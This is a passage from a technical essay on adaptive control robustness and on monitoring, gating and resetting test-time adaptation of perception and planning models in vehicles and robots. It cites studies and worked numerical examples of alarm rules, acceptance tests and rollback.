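A more varied command would distinguish the two pairs, because they respond differently to changes. Control engineers call such input "sufficiently rich" or persistently exciting, and Annaswamy and Fradkov list it as one of the main ways to make an adaptive controller robust. The variation must be at frequencies where the designer's model is accurate, since the wave at 16.1 radians a second was varied enough to cause the failure. An aircraft in level cruise gets little variation unless the controller adds small manoeuvres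 of its own, and these disturb the flight. Feldbaum described this conflict between probing and caution in 1960.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. The work stirred so much discussion that when Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a journal version, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. According to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers developed a series of robustness modifications after their example, and adaptive control was later widely used in industry.

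### What each remedy guarantees

Applied to the gain that can only rise, with the same disturbance of 0.1, three of these modifications give the following results.

| Adaptive law | Final gain | Remaining deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Rises until the loop fails at 16.2 | Shrinks until then |
| Dead zone: no adaptation while x is within ±0.02 | 6.0 | 0.020 |
| Leakage: k′ = γx² − 0.001k | 2.9 | 0.054 |
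| Projection: k may not exceed 10 | 10 | 0.011 |

A dead zone switches adaptation off when the error is small, which is where the Lyapunov proof breaks down. The gain is then certain to stop rising under any bounded disturbance, at roughly a + d/δ, where δ is the half-width of the zone. That value can still be too high. If the disturbance were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the gain would rise toward 21 and the loop would fail before the gain got there. A designer therefore has to know how large the disturbances can be and accept that the controller will never correct errors inside the zone.

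Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero, or towards a chosen safe value. It keeps the gain bounded without requiring the designer to know the size of the disturbance, although a large enough disturbance could again push it past 16.2. During a quiet spell, the gain falls below a, the aircraft becomes unstable, and a burst of error has to drive the gain back up. Even with no disturbance, the example settles with a deviation of 0.03. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare modifications of this kind to regularisation in machine learning, which includes penalties for moving away from a source model.

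Projection returns the gain to a permitted range whenever an update would take it outside. It is the only one of the three methods that lets the designer choose the limit directly. The guarantee holds only if every gain the controller can settle on within that range works with the real dynamics, and at least one is strong enough for the conditions. If damage raised *a* above 10, no permitted gain would steady the aircraft. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable limits for a class of neglected dynamics, proves that all the signals then stay bounded, and demonstrates the result on Rohrs's example. P²-TTA uses similar clipping, but with limits that move with the model.

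Limiting the speed of adaptation gives a weaker guarantee. Making γ ten times smaller would delay the failure in the example from 32 hours to almost two weeks, but would not prevent it. Slow adaptation avoids exciting fast dynamics, but an aircraft that loses part of its tail needs a controller that adapts quickly. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, has worked on controllers that estimate changes quickly but filter out rapid commands before they reach the actuators. The location of the filter matters, because Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the measured output or the error did not stop the drift. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has since flown an adaptive controller from the University of Illinois.

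Dydek and colleagues' newer X-15 controller combines several of these ideas. Its leakage acts only when the parameters exceed a preset size. It also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from control surfaces that have reached their limits, and excludes that part from adaptation. The MH-96 had no such protection against saturation.

### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose controller included a neural network that learned in flight. A conventional calculation used a stored model of the undamaged aircraft to turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. The network added a correction and adjusted its weights to reduce the tracking error. To imitate damage, engineers used software to freeze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. With adaptation on, pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in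 roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reinforced each other.

NASA confined the network's correction to a window that could move only slowly, so the software clipped any sudden jump. If the correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long or reached an outer limit, the aircraft automatically went back to its conventional controller. The pilot could also switch the network off. The automatic switch matters because in the X-15 accident, disengaging the adaptive system was one more task for an overloaded pilot.

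These limits, along with a trained test pilot and a failure that the software could remove at once, made the flights acceptable as research. The flights did not show what the network would learn in other conditions. NASA engineers wrote in 2008 that learning controllers had not reached commercial aircraft because nobody had settled how to certify their software.

### What carries over to deep networks

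Adaptive controllers and deep networks drift for similar reasons. The update rule keeps responding to an error it cannot remove, and the parameters move in directions that the current data do not constrain. On an empty motorway, a car's perception model receives about as little variety in its input as Rohrs's controller did under a constant command. In both fields, a short test can end while the measured error is still falling.

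The proofs are harder to transfer because they depend on a measured tracking error and a known structure. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that a standard proof assumes that some fixed parameter setting would make the system match its reference model, and that the designer knows which way the control acts. If a wiring fault reversed the control in the example, x′ would be (a + k)x, and the law would drive the aircraft out of control faster and faster.

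A perception model has no tracking error to measure. An aircraft's gyroscopes show within milliseconds how far its rotation differs from the command, but nothing in a car checks whether an object the model labels "cyclist" is really a cyclist. Entropy cannot replace that check because it is computed from the model's own output. A dead zone based on entropy would stop adaptation when the model was confident, even if it was wrong.

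Robot controllers are closer to the aircraft case, since a robot can often measure or estimate its own motion. Neural-Fly adapts only a few linear coefficients and has a stability proof. A method that changes a whole policy lacks this linear structure, and Annaswamy and Fradkov write that proving the stability of controllers based on reinforcement learning is difficult, with few results so far.

Projection is easy to copy, since software can confine any set of parameters to a box around the source model. It is harder to show that every model in the box is safe. In the one-gain example, an engineer can calculate that every gain from 2 to 10 gives a stable loop. But a box around the roughly 1,180 parameters that P²-TTA changed in ST-P3 has about 10^355 corners, and even testing them all would not show that the interior is safe, because a network's output does not vary linearly with its parameters.

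## How can anyone tell that an adapting model is failing when there are no labels?

Before release, developers can measure a model's error rate on labelled test images. Nobody labels what the model sees on the road, so software has to infer mistakes from other evidence. The model's own confidence is an unreliable sign, because Tent and many later methods raise it whether or not the answers are right.

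The mix of predicted classes is ambiguous too. A collapsed model predicts the same class over and over, but so does a healthy model on a motorway where every object is a car. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that, without labels, software can't determine whether the repetition comes from the model or the data.

### Running risk and the alarm rule

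Schirmer and colleagues designed a runtime monitor for adapting classifiers that works without labels and limits the chance of a false alarm. It extends an earlier method that uses labels.

Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. The risk is then the probability of an error. If p_k is the adapted model at step k and R_k(p_k) is its risk on the data arriving at that moment, the running risk is the average so far:

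R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k), for k from 1 to t.

The monitor tests whether R̄_t exceeds the source model's risk on its own kind of data, R_0(p_0), by more than a tolerance ε. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the software works with bounds. For the source risk, it takes the error rate on N stored, labelled images and adds a margin:

U = measured error + √(log(1/α_source)/N).

With 1,000 images and α_source = 0.025, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, and the true source risk is below U with probability at least 97.5%.

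The running risk needs a different kind of bound because the software checks it after every batch. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one check. Over thousands of checks, chance alone will eventually produce a misleading one. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L_1, L_2, … that avoids this problem:

P(R̄_t ≥ L_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α_test.

Each bound is looser than an ordinary interval would be at that step, but all of them hold together, however long the monitoring lasts. The alarm goes off when

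L_t > U + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability over the whole run is at most α_test + α_source. Schirmer and colleagues set these to 17.5% and 2.5%, a total of 20%, and usually used a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

### Removing the labels

To do without labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty about each prediction, u = 1 − max_c p_c, where max_c p_c is the probability of the most likely class. It treats a prediction as doubtful when u is above a threshold λ_k. The error rate then breaks down exactly:

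P(wrong) = P(doubtful) − P(doubtful and right) + P(confident and wrong).

Software can count the doubtful predictions, but the other two terms depend on the right answers. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, on average over the steps so far,

P(doubtful and right, in use) ≤ P(doubtful and right, on source data) + P(confident and wrong, in use).

Substituting this into the breakdown gives a lower limit on the running risk:

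R̄_t ≥ (1/t) Σ P(u_k > λ_k) − P(u_0 > λ_0 and the source model is right).

The first term comes from the unlabelled stream and the second from the stored labelled images. The monitor puts a confidence sequence around this estimate and applies the same alarm rule.

A fixed threshold would soon stop working, because Tent lowers the uncertainty of right and wrong answers alike. After each update, the software runs the stored images through the new model and chooses the λ_k that best separates its mistakes from its correct answers. The measure is the F1 score,

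F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts doubtful wrong answers, FP doubtful right ones and FN confident wrong ones. With 1,000 stored images and batches of 32, the model has to process about 31 stored images for every new one. Schirmer and colleagues report that 100 stored images worked nearly as well, with a slight delay under a gradual shift. That is surprising, since the published formula would raise the margin on the source risk from 6 to 19 percentage points.

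### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a source model misclassifies 10% of its 1,000 stored images. Then U is about 16%, and a tolerance of 5 points puts the limit at 21%. The source model is doubtful but right on another 6% of the stored images. Two cars adapt this model in fog, and both adapted versions end up wrong 36% of the time.

| Share of predictions in fog | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
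| Doubtful and wrong | 31% | 12% |
| Confident and wrong | 5% | 24% |
| Doubtful and right | 9% | 3% |
| Confident and right | 55% | 61% |
| Label-free estimate (all doubtful − 6%) | 34% | 9% |

In car A, the estimated error of 34% is close to the true error. If the sampling margin is 15 points after 20 batches and 10 points after 50, the lower bound rises from 19% to 24%, and the alarm goes off somewhere between batches 20 and 50. In car B, the estimate stays at 9% and the alarm never goes off.

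The assumption holds in both cars, and more easily in car B, because confident mistakes are on the larger side of the inequality. These mistakes leave the false-alarm guarantee intact but make the monitor miss the failure, so a silent alarm is not evidence that the error rate is low.

### What the experiments found

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on photographs with added noise, American school portraits and satellite images. In the portraits and satellite images, the shift came from the passage of time. For example, a model trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 had to classify those from 1970 to 2013. The adaptation methods included Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, which also uses pseudo-labels.

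The alarm did not go off on ordinary photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under the most severe noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps for every method. Treating average uncertainty as the error rate worked much worse. It missed the rise in error on the portraits with every method and gave a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary photographs.

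The monitor also detected a collapse. The researchers ran Tent with a very high learning rate until it put every image in one class, and the alarm followed shortly afterwards. Recalibration probably explains how a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty could detect this. A collapsed model also gets nearly all the stored images wrong, so the best threshold treats almost every prediction as doubtful. Recalibration doesn't help when a model still classifies the stored clear images well and makes confident mistakes only in fog.

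The alarm failed under severe noise for two methods, T3A and STAD, that adapt only a network's last layer. They rescale that layer at each step, which leaves the uncertainties too similar to separate right answers from wrong ones. Measuring the distance from each image to the nearest class's typical representation worked better than using uncertainty. An engineer would have to know which proxy suits a method before release, because checking this requires labelled data from the shifted conditions.

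### What the guarantee is worth in a vehicle

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. That suits an operator whose main expense is retraining, but in a car a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences. A delay of 25 batches of 32 images is 800 images, which a camera sampled ten times a second takes 80 seconds to collect. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.2 km in that time. This delay was also for the easiest case, in which the noise was severe from the first image.

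Averaging over the whole run makes later failures slower to detect. Suppose a car drives for an hour with an error rate of 10%, at ten images a second, and then its model collapses and gets every image wrong. Even if every error is detected, the running risk passes the 21% limit from the example only after another 5,000 images, or more than eight minutes. The software could start a new average every minute, but each restart would add its own permitted chance of a false alarm and discard the evidence gathered so far.

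The proof also assumes independent data. A car that waits behind a lorry for a minute collects 600 near-copies of one scene. If the model is unsure about the lorry, the monitor counts 600 doubtful predictions as separate evidence. Using one image every five seconds would reduce the correlation, but collecting 800 images would then take more than an hour.

The published monitor covers classification. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no uncertain prediction to count. A planner's path has no class probability unless it comes from a scored list, as in Hydra-MDP. The alarm rule would work with any loss that has a known maximum, but applying it to planning would still require a proxy that separates good paths from bad ones.

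An error rate counts all errors equally, whether the model misreads a billboard or misses a child. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rated missed objects by the braking or steering needed to avoid them, and phantom objects by the speed the car would lose. On two collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. An adapting model could therefore make fewer errors overall while making more of the dangerous ones. Rating errors this way requires labelled recordings, so it can help developers choose test scenes but cannot replace a monitor on the road.

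### What a few true labels add

A small supply of correct labels removes the need to trust the model's uncertainty. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine one labelled image with 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A separate, larger network predicts labels for the unlabelled images, and the method uses the labelled images to correct for its errors. For example, the monitored model might disagree with the larger network on 20% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, it might disagree on 19% but be wrong on 26%. The method would add this 7-point difference to the 20% and estimate an error rate of 27%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the larger network is.

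Zhang and colleagues compared this with Schirmer's label-free monitor on small photographs with slowly increasing noise. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test. But the classifier was frozen, and Schirmer's threshold recalibration is designed for models that change, so the result doesn't establish how well the label-free monitor would work on an adapting model.

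Even with labels, small increases in error take a long time to confirm. For a monitor that uses only labels, Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate delay of

T = log(1/α)/(sΔ − ψ(s)v), with ψ(s) = −log(1 − s) − s.

Here Δ is the amount by which the error rate exceeds the limit, v is the variance of the error measured at each step, α is the permitted false-alarm probability and s is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. Detection takes about 90 steps if the limit is 20% and about 310 if it is 25%, assuming one label per step, α = 0.2, an error rate of 30% and the best choice of s.

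Labels are most useful where two versions of a model disagree, because an answer they share doesn't show which version is better. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* describes PORTAL, a system that records the predictions of the unchanged model and several adapted versions, then requests labels for the images most likely to show which version is better. One adaptation method worked well on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but when the same images arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. PORTAL detected the problem and reached 51.3% by choosing a version for each batch. On CIFAR-10-C, it needed about 610 labels to match the accuracy of a simpler selection rule that used about 7,070.

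The labelled images have to be representative. If they favour the worse version, collecting more of them only makes the wrong choice more certain. A robotaxi company would risk this if it labelled only the moments when a remote operator stepped in, because the sample would miss high-confidence mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input is from the training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), its purpose is to recognise when a system has left the conditions it was designed for, such as when a car built for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The review adds that models also make errors well inside those conditions, where the inputs are not unusual enough to trigger the detector. With an adapting model, the detector can also raise false alarms,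 because the model may have learned to handle scenes that differ from its training data.

Novelty can be only weakly linked to failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) examined VAD, a planner, on the nuScenes driving dataset. A planned path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's or introduced a collision. About 31% of frames met this definition. The paper compared monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a higher warning score than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Novelty in the camera features had an AUROC of 0.500, and novelty in VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene had an AUROC of 0.526.

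A small network trained on labelled failures scored 0.900 when it used the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, which are available in any car. A network that used VAD's internal planning signals scored 0.844. Discarding the 20% of frames with the highest warning scores lowered the failure rate of the accepted plans from 31% to 17%.

The monitors were least useful for the failures that matter most. For plans that came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, both kinds scored only about 0.70. For plans that ended in the wrong direction, the score was 0.922 overall but close to guessing within sharp turns, because the monitors mainly distinguished turns from straight roads, which are easier. Novelty was of some use in another task, mapping lanes, where it scored up to 0.729, but a monitor that used only the finished map reached 0.825.

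Advani and colleagues worked with recorded drives and frozen models. A monitor trained on a frozen planner's failures may lose accuracy as the planner adapts, because its new weights can make it fail in different situations. Detecting that loss requires labelled failures from the adapted planner.

### Disagreement and unexpected motion

Comparing two independent estimates of the same scene can reveal an error without relying on either model's confidence. If a camera model reports an empty lane and a radar model reports a stationary object in it, at least one is wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that checks different perception models for inconsistencies and has a second component for unfamiliar scenes. The monitor detected inconsistencies in a first, qualitative evaluation, but the switch to a fallback had not yet been validated. Agreement is weaker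 evidence than disagreement, because two camera models trained on similar data can miss the same cyclist. If one model also learns from the other's outputs during use, the two will agree more often whether or not they are right.

A check that takes less compute is to compare the adapted model's output with that of a frozen copy of the source model. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) does this for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. For each image, the software examines how the pixels on which the two outputs differ form connected patches. The method needs no labels or gradients.

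Successful adaptation also makes a model disagree with its frozen copy. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, an adapted model was 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the source model on the hardest images, so the two must have disagreed on at least 12.6% of them. Comparison with a frozen copy is therefore more informative in conditions where developers know the copy works, such as clear weather, than in the conditions that call for adaptation.

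The difference between planned and observed motion is a physical measurement. A robot that repeatedly ends up short of its planned position has a problem, even if its network is confident. But like P²-TTA's motion objective, this difference does not reveal a bad plan that the machine carries out accurately. If updates directly reduce the difference, as they do in P²-TTA, a low value shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A monitor should therefore rely on a measurement that the update rule does not use.

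### Alarm thresholds for robots

Robot developers often set an alarm threshold from recordings of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple case of conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. It takes the highest warning score from each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of them. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

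*FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold vary during a task, because warning scores rise and fall even when the robot is working normally. It also compares the time of each alarm with the time the failure began, which matters because an alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the object.

The 5% figure no longer holds when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to test failure detectors on vision-language-action models, including π0 and its variant π0-FAST. SAFE, an existing detector, predicts failure from a policy's internal signals. SAFECAST trains and calibrates the same kind of detector on deliberately altered runs as well as unaltered ones. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings and, for comparison, includes a rule that always predicts failure.

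| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in every comparison, but with π0 on the real arm, both had lower F1 scores than the rule that always predicts failure. That rule does well on F1 because more than half of the real runs failed, though it would be useless in operation. The detectors' low scores still suggest that a detector can miss many failures in conditions its developers did not prepare it for.

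Rajaprakash and colleagues monitored frozen policies. Adaptation would add a second mismatch, because the threshold comes from successful runs of the source policy while the scores would come from the adapted policy. This especially affects internal signals, since an update can change them even when the robot moves as before.

### Replaying stored scenes

A vehicle can also carry a set of old labelled test scenes and periodically test the adapted model on them. Of the checks described here, only this one measures the model's true error rate without new labels, though only for the conditions in those scenes.

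Replay also resolves the ambiguity about one-sided answers, because developers know what the stored set contains. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) periodically reclassifies a bank of K stored samples and calculates the largest share that the model assigns to a single class:

σ = (1/K) max_j (number of samples assigned to class j).

In a bank with one image from each of 1,000 classes, a perfect model would assign 0.1% of the images to its most frequently predicted class, and a fully collapsed model would assign 100%. Calculating this share requires no labels. Features inside the network that become highly correlated are another sign of collapse, according to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025). Neither sign would reveal a model that confuses only cyclists with pedestrians. Detecting that error requires labels for the stored scenes and enough scenes that show cyclists.

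Rare errors are harder to find. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent scenes, its true error rate on such scenes could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Replaying 1,000 single-frame scenes would take about four minutes at the 244 milliseconds per frame that Hydra-MDP needed on a data-centre processor. Unless adaptation paused during the replay, the result would apply only to the weights the model had when the replay began.

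Recorded scenes test a walking policy less well than a classifier, because a recording cannot show where a different step would have taken the robot. A simulator could, if it reproduced the conditions the robot had adapted to, such as a worn motor or a load. Stored scenes for cars can also omit the conditions a model has adapted to. A model that has adapted to fog may still pass every stored clear-weather scene, which would show that it can still handle clear weather but leave its error rate in fog unknown.

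## When should adaptation start, stop and be undone?

An update rule such as Tent specifies how a model's parameters change, but not when they may change or what happens if the change does harm. A robot or vehicle needs control logic around the learner for that. A full version would run through these steps:

1. Detect a shift in the incoming data or in the model's outputs.
2. Decide whether the machine may adapt now. The rule might forbid it during emergency braking or after a sensor fault.
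3. Propose an update on a copy of the parameters, while the current ones stay in control.
4. Limit the size of the update.
5. Test the candidate.
6. Accept or reject it.
7. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters that the software can restore later.
8. If problems appear, reset to a checkpoint or to the source model, or freeze the parameters.

P²-TTA, the driving method described earlier, proposes, limits and tests an update on every frame. Fang and colleagues leave the question of when to trigger, pause and resume adaptation to future work.

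### Continuous and triggered adaptation

Most methods update on every input, as *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (2023) observed. Continuous adaptation can't miss the start of a shift, but it keeps changing the model when there is little left to gain. In *Hybrid-TTA*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) ran a model that labels every pixel of a street scene through the same images of fog, night, rain and snow ten times. In the first round, the model adapted with Tent scored 69.0 out of 100 in fog, level with the unadapted model's 69.1. By the tenth round, its score had fallen to 61.8 in fog and from 40.2 to 29.8 at night.

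A trigger can prevent some of this damage, but it can go off late or without cause. A late trigger leaves the source model running in conditions it handles badly, while a false one uses computing time to change a model that was working.

Hybrid-TTA uses shift detection to choose how much to update, not whether to update at all. It measures the disagreement, L, between a student model and its slowly changing teacher, which tends to jump when the weather changes. The software compares L with a running threshold,

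τ_{t+1} = 0.999τ_t + 0.001L_t,

and treats the image as a shift if L_t is greater than τ_t times a sensitivity constant. It then updates all the weights. Otherwise it updates only some small added modules, which hold about 0.1% of the parameters. The threshold starts at zero, so a newly deployed model begins with full updates.

Over the ten rounds, the unadapted model averaged 56.7, small updates alone 59.3, full updates alone 61.9, and switching between them 62.2. Switching beat full updates by only 0.3 points, but its advantage would probably grow on a longer run, because full updates did well for three rounds and then declined. Switching also raised the speed from 1.6 to 2.0 images a second on a workstation graphics card, which is still far too slow for driving.

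An older detector, from *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2023), has a fixed threshold and keeps full updates on for a set period after each detection. When Park and colleagues tested it on street scenes with five intensities of artificial rain, it was late to start and stop full updates. It started them only at the heaviest intensity and continued them into the two lightest intensities of the next round. It scored 64.7, compared with 66.7 for the running threshold.

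If fog thickens slowly enough, a running threshold rises along with the disagreement and the trigger may never go off. A designer could add a fixed upper limit to catch this.

An adapting system also needs to detect when a shift ends, as when a car that has adapted to a dark tunnel drives out into sunlight. *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024) notes that scale and shift parameters fitted to one set of conditions may be wrong for the next, so its detector tracks how far the network's internal features are from those of the source data.

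### Whether an update should go ahead

Detecting a shift does not mean that adapting will help. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, adaptation barely changed average accuracy on a set of heart scans but lowered accuracy on 58.7% of them.

A few true labels can greatly improve the choice of whether to adapt. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* compared an unchanged model with an alternative on 816 batches of images. Always using the alternative lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Using it only when it made fewer errors on three labelled images from the batch raised accuracy by 2.3 points. However, selecting by labels gained less than always using the alternative where the alternative was usually better. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for always applying an update.

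Without labels, no test can determine in general whether an update helps. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Two situations can have identical inputs even though the right answer is always "no" in one and always "yes" in the other. An update that helps in one hurts in the other, and software that receives only the inputs cannot tell which situation it is in. Every label-free acceptance test therefore depends on an assumption about how the right answers relate to the inputs.

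Their own rule makes the assumption explicit. Let

D = error rate of the candidate − error rate of the current model,

both in the new conditions. The software calculates an upper bound on D and accepts the candidate only if the bound is below −ξ, where ξ is a required margin of improvement. The bound starts from the measured difference on labelled source data. It then adds an allowance for the change in the inputs and another for possible changes in the right answers, which has to come from an assumption or from newly labelled data.

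In a simple artificial problem, the best version of this rule accepted a helpful update in all 1,000 trials and never accepted a harmful one. On real data about forest types, it rejected every update. Some of these would have raised the error rate, by up to 2.75 percentage points, but a check with 10,000 new labels found that others would have brought small gains. For neural networks on corrupted photographs, one of the allowances alone averaged 45.9 points, so no realistic update could pass. Ariq and colleagues regard a useful guarantee for unrestricted neural networks as an open problem.

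*Should This Case Be Adapted?* offers a practical test without a guarantee. It applies one trial update to each image and then runs the patch comparison described earlier. Using thresholds from a labelled set, the software undoes the update for the most suspicious images and allows limited or fuller adaptation for the others. On the heart scans, it undid 130 of 230 updates and lowered the share of worsened scans from 58.7% to 20.0%, with no change in average accuracy. On prostate scans, it lost almost all the benefit of adaptation. Accuracy was 0.738 without adaptation, 0.752 with one update for every scan and 0.739 with the selective rule.

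The reliability of the warning signal also depended on the size of the updates. In real driving scenes, the number of changed patches had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of changes that did harm. With a learning rate 20 times higher and twice as many steps, the correlation was −0.15. An engineer who makes the updates larger would therefore have to validate the acceptance test again.

Some robot systems check feedback before learning from it. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that validates feedback from a separate inspection component before updating its models or adding a safety rule.

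### P²-TTA's stabilisation procedure

P²-TTA clips each proposed parameter to within 0.005 of a moving average of past parameters. It then rejects the update unless the clipped parameters give a smaller error in planned position than the current ones on the same earlier frame. After a rejection, it also restores the internal state of Adam, the optimiser that computes updates from running averages of past gradients. The moving average then shifts a fifth of the way towards the parameters in use.

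Fang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using UniAD under severe image noise, with these recovery rates:

| Version | Trajectory accuracy recovered | Collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| No moving average | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| No clipping | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| No accept-or-reject step | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| None of the three | 13.6% | 21.2% |

Without the accept-or-reject step, the collision rate was 0.96%, slightly worse than the 0.95% of the unadapted model, although trajectory accuracy still improved.

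The last row shows that removing all three parts did less harm to collision recovery than removing any one of them. The parts therefore interact, and no fixed benefit can be assigned to each from the table. The effect also varied between models. On ST-P3, collision recovery was 32.1% without stabilisation and 31.3% with it. The ablation is good evidence that the acceptance step mattered for UniAD under this noise, but weak evidence about other planners.

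Because the clipping range moves with the model, small steps can add up to a large distance from the source model. If a parameter goes to the edge of its permitted range at every step, it is 0.005 above the average each time, and the average then follows by a fifth of that, 0.001. The parameter could move by 0.044 after 40 updates, about the length of one test scene, and by 1.004 after 1,000. That is a very large change for a scale parameter, which typically starts training at 1. This could not happen in the experiments because the software restored the source parameters at the end of each scene, but a real journey has no such boundaries. A second clip around the source parameters would set a firm limit, but it might also remove much of the benefit, as a similar penalty did for the walking robot that used TEMPO.

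The acceptance test uses the same error as the motion objective, so it does not measure collision risk either. It accepts any improvement, even one smaller than the positioning error. It also reuses the frame and observed position that helped produce the candidate. A different recent frame would provide a more independent test.

Adaptation can reduce collisions even when positioning is poor. With position errors of about 4 metres, P²-TTA did not improve UniAD's trajectory accuracy, but the collision rate fell from 2.68% to 1.43%. A rule that switched adaptation off at that level of error would have lost this benefit, at least on these recorded drives.

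### Checkpoints and resets

Acceptance tests let some bad updates through, so the software also needs a way to undo them later. The simplest way is to reset fully to the source model on a fixed schedule, as Press and colleagues proposed in *RDumb*. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* measured the immediate effect of resetting every 1,000 batches on a long stream of severely corrupted photographs. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and the others raised it by an average of 4.3. On average, a reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

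Resetting was still much better than never resetting, because the model collapsed without resets. Accuracy over the whole stream was 9.8% with resets and 0.3% without them. However, a reset can lower accuracy immediately, while its benefit comes later. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy. With 64 images per batch, a vehicle's camera recording ten images a second would need about 23 minutes to supply that many batches.

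The same work proposes Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which resets only when the model's answers become unusually one-sided. The software averages the model's class scores over a batch, converts them into probabilities p_c and computes

C = Σ_c p_c log p_c.

C is close to zero when one class dominates and strongly negative when the predictions are varied. A reset happens when C rises above its own running average, C̄. The share of layers that the software restores is

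r = r_0 + λ(C − C̄),

starting from the output end of the network, where this kind of damage tends to begin. About 38% of these resets still lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches.

How well a fixed reset schedule works also depends on how regularly conditions change. Periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when each corruption lasted equally long, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the lengths were random. ASR reached 21.2% in the first test and 21.6% in the second. The second test is closer to driving because weather and traffic change irregularly.

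Resetting too late did more harm than resetting too often. Lowering ASR's threshold produced more unnecessary resets, but accuracy improved. Delaying the resets of another method, ETA, cut its accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% it achieved with no resets. Late resets do harm partly because ASR keeps an average of past parameters and pulls the model back towards it after a reset, so a delay lets damaged parameters into the average.

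That result matters for choosing checkpoints because the newest checkpoint before an alarm is the most likely to contain the fault. If a monitor can take ten minutes to notice a failure, the software has to keep checkpoints more than ten minutes old, and it should treat each new one as provisional until ten minutes have passed without an alarm. It could also run each checkpoint on stored test scenes before marking it as safe to restore.

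The preference for early resets may not suit vehicles. An unnecessary reset makes a photo classifier somewhat less accurate for a while, but it could change a car's planned path halfway round a bend.

Researchers also disagree on whether the source model is a good place to return to. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, adding ASR to ROID with a transformer raised accuracy on the hardest images from 14.3% to 28.1%. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, the same combination lowered accuracy on a different copy of the benchmark. ROID's results without resets varied widely between runs, which may explain part of the conflict. In the second study, blocking resets while the source model's recent predictions were very uncertain raised the average accuracy of the study's own method from 16.8% to 23.6%, though it did not work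 reliably on every run.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back an update restores the model's parameters, but not the machine's position or speed. If a bad update has let a car drift half a metre towards the next lane at 100 km/h, the restored model has to recover from a situation that its own driving might never have produced.

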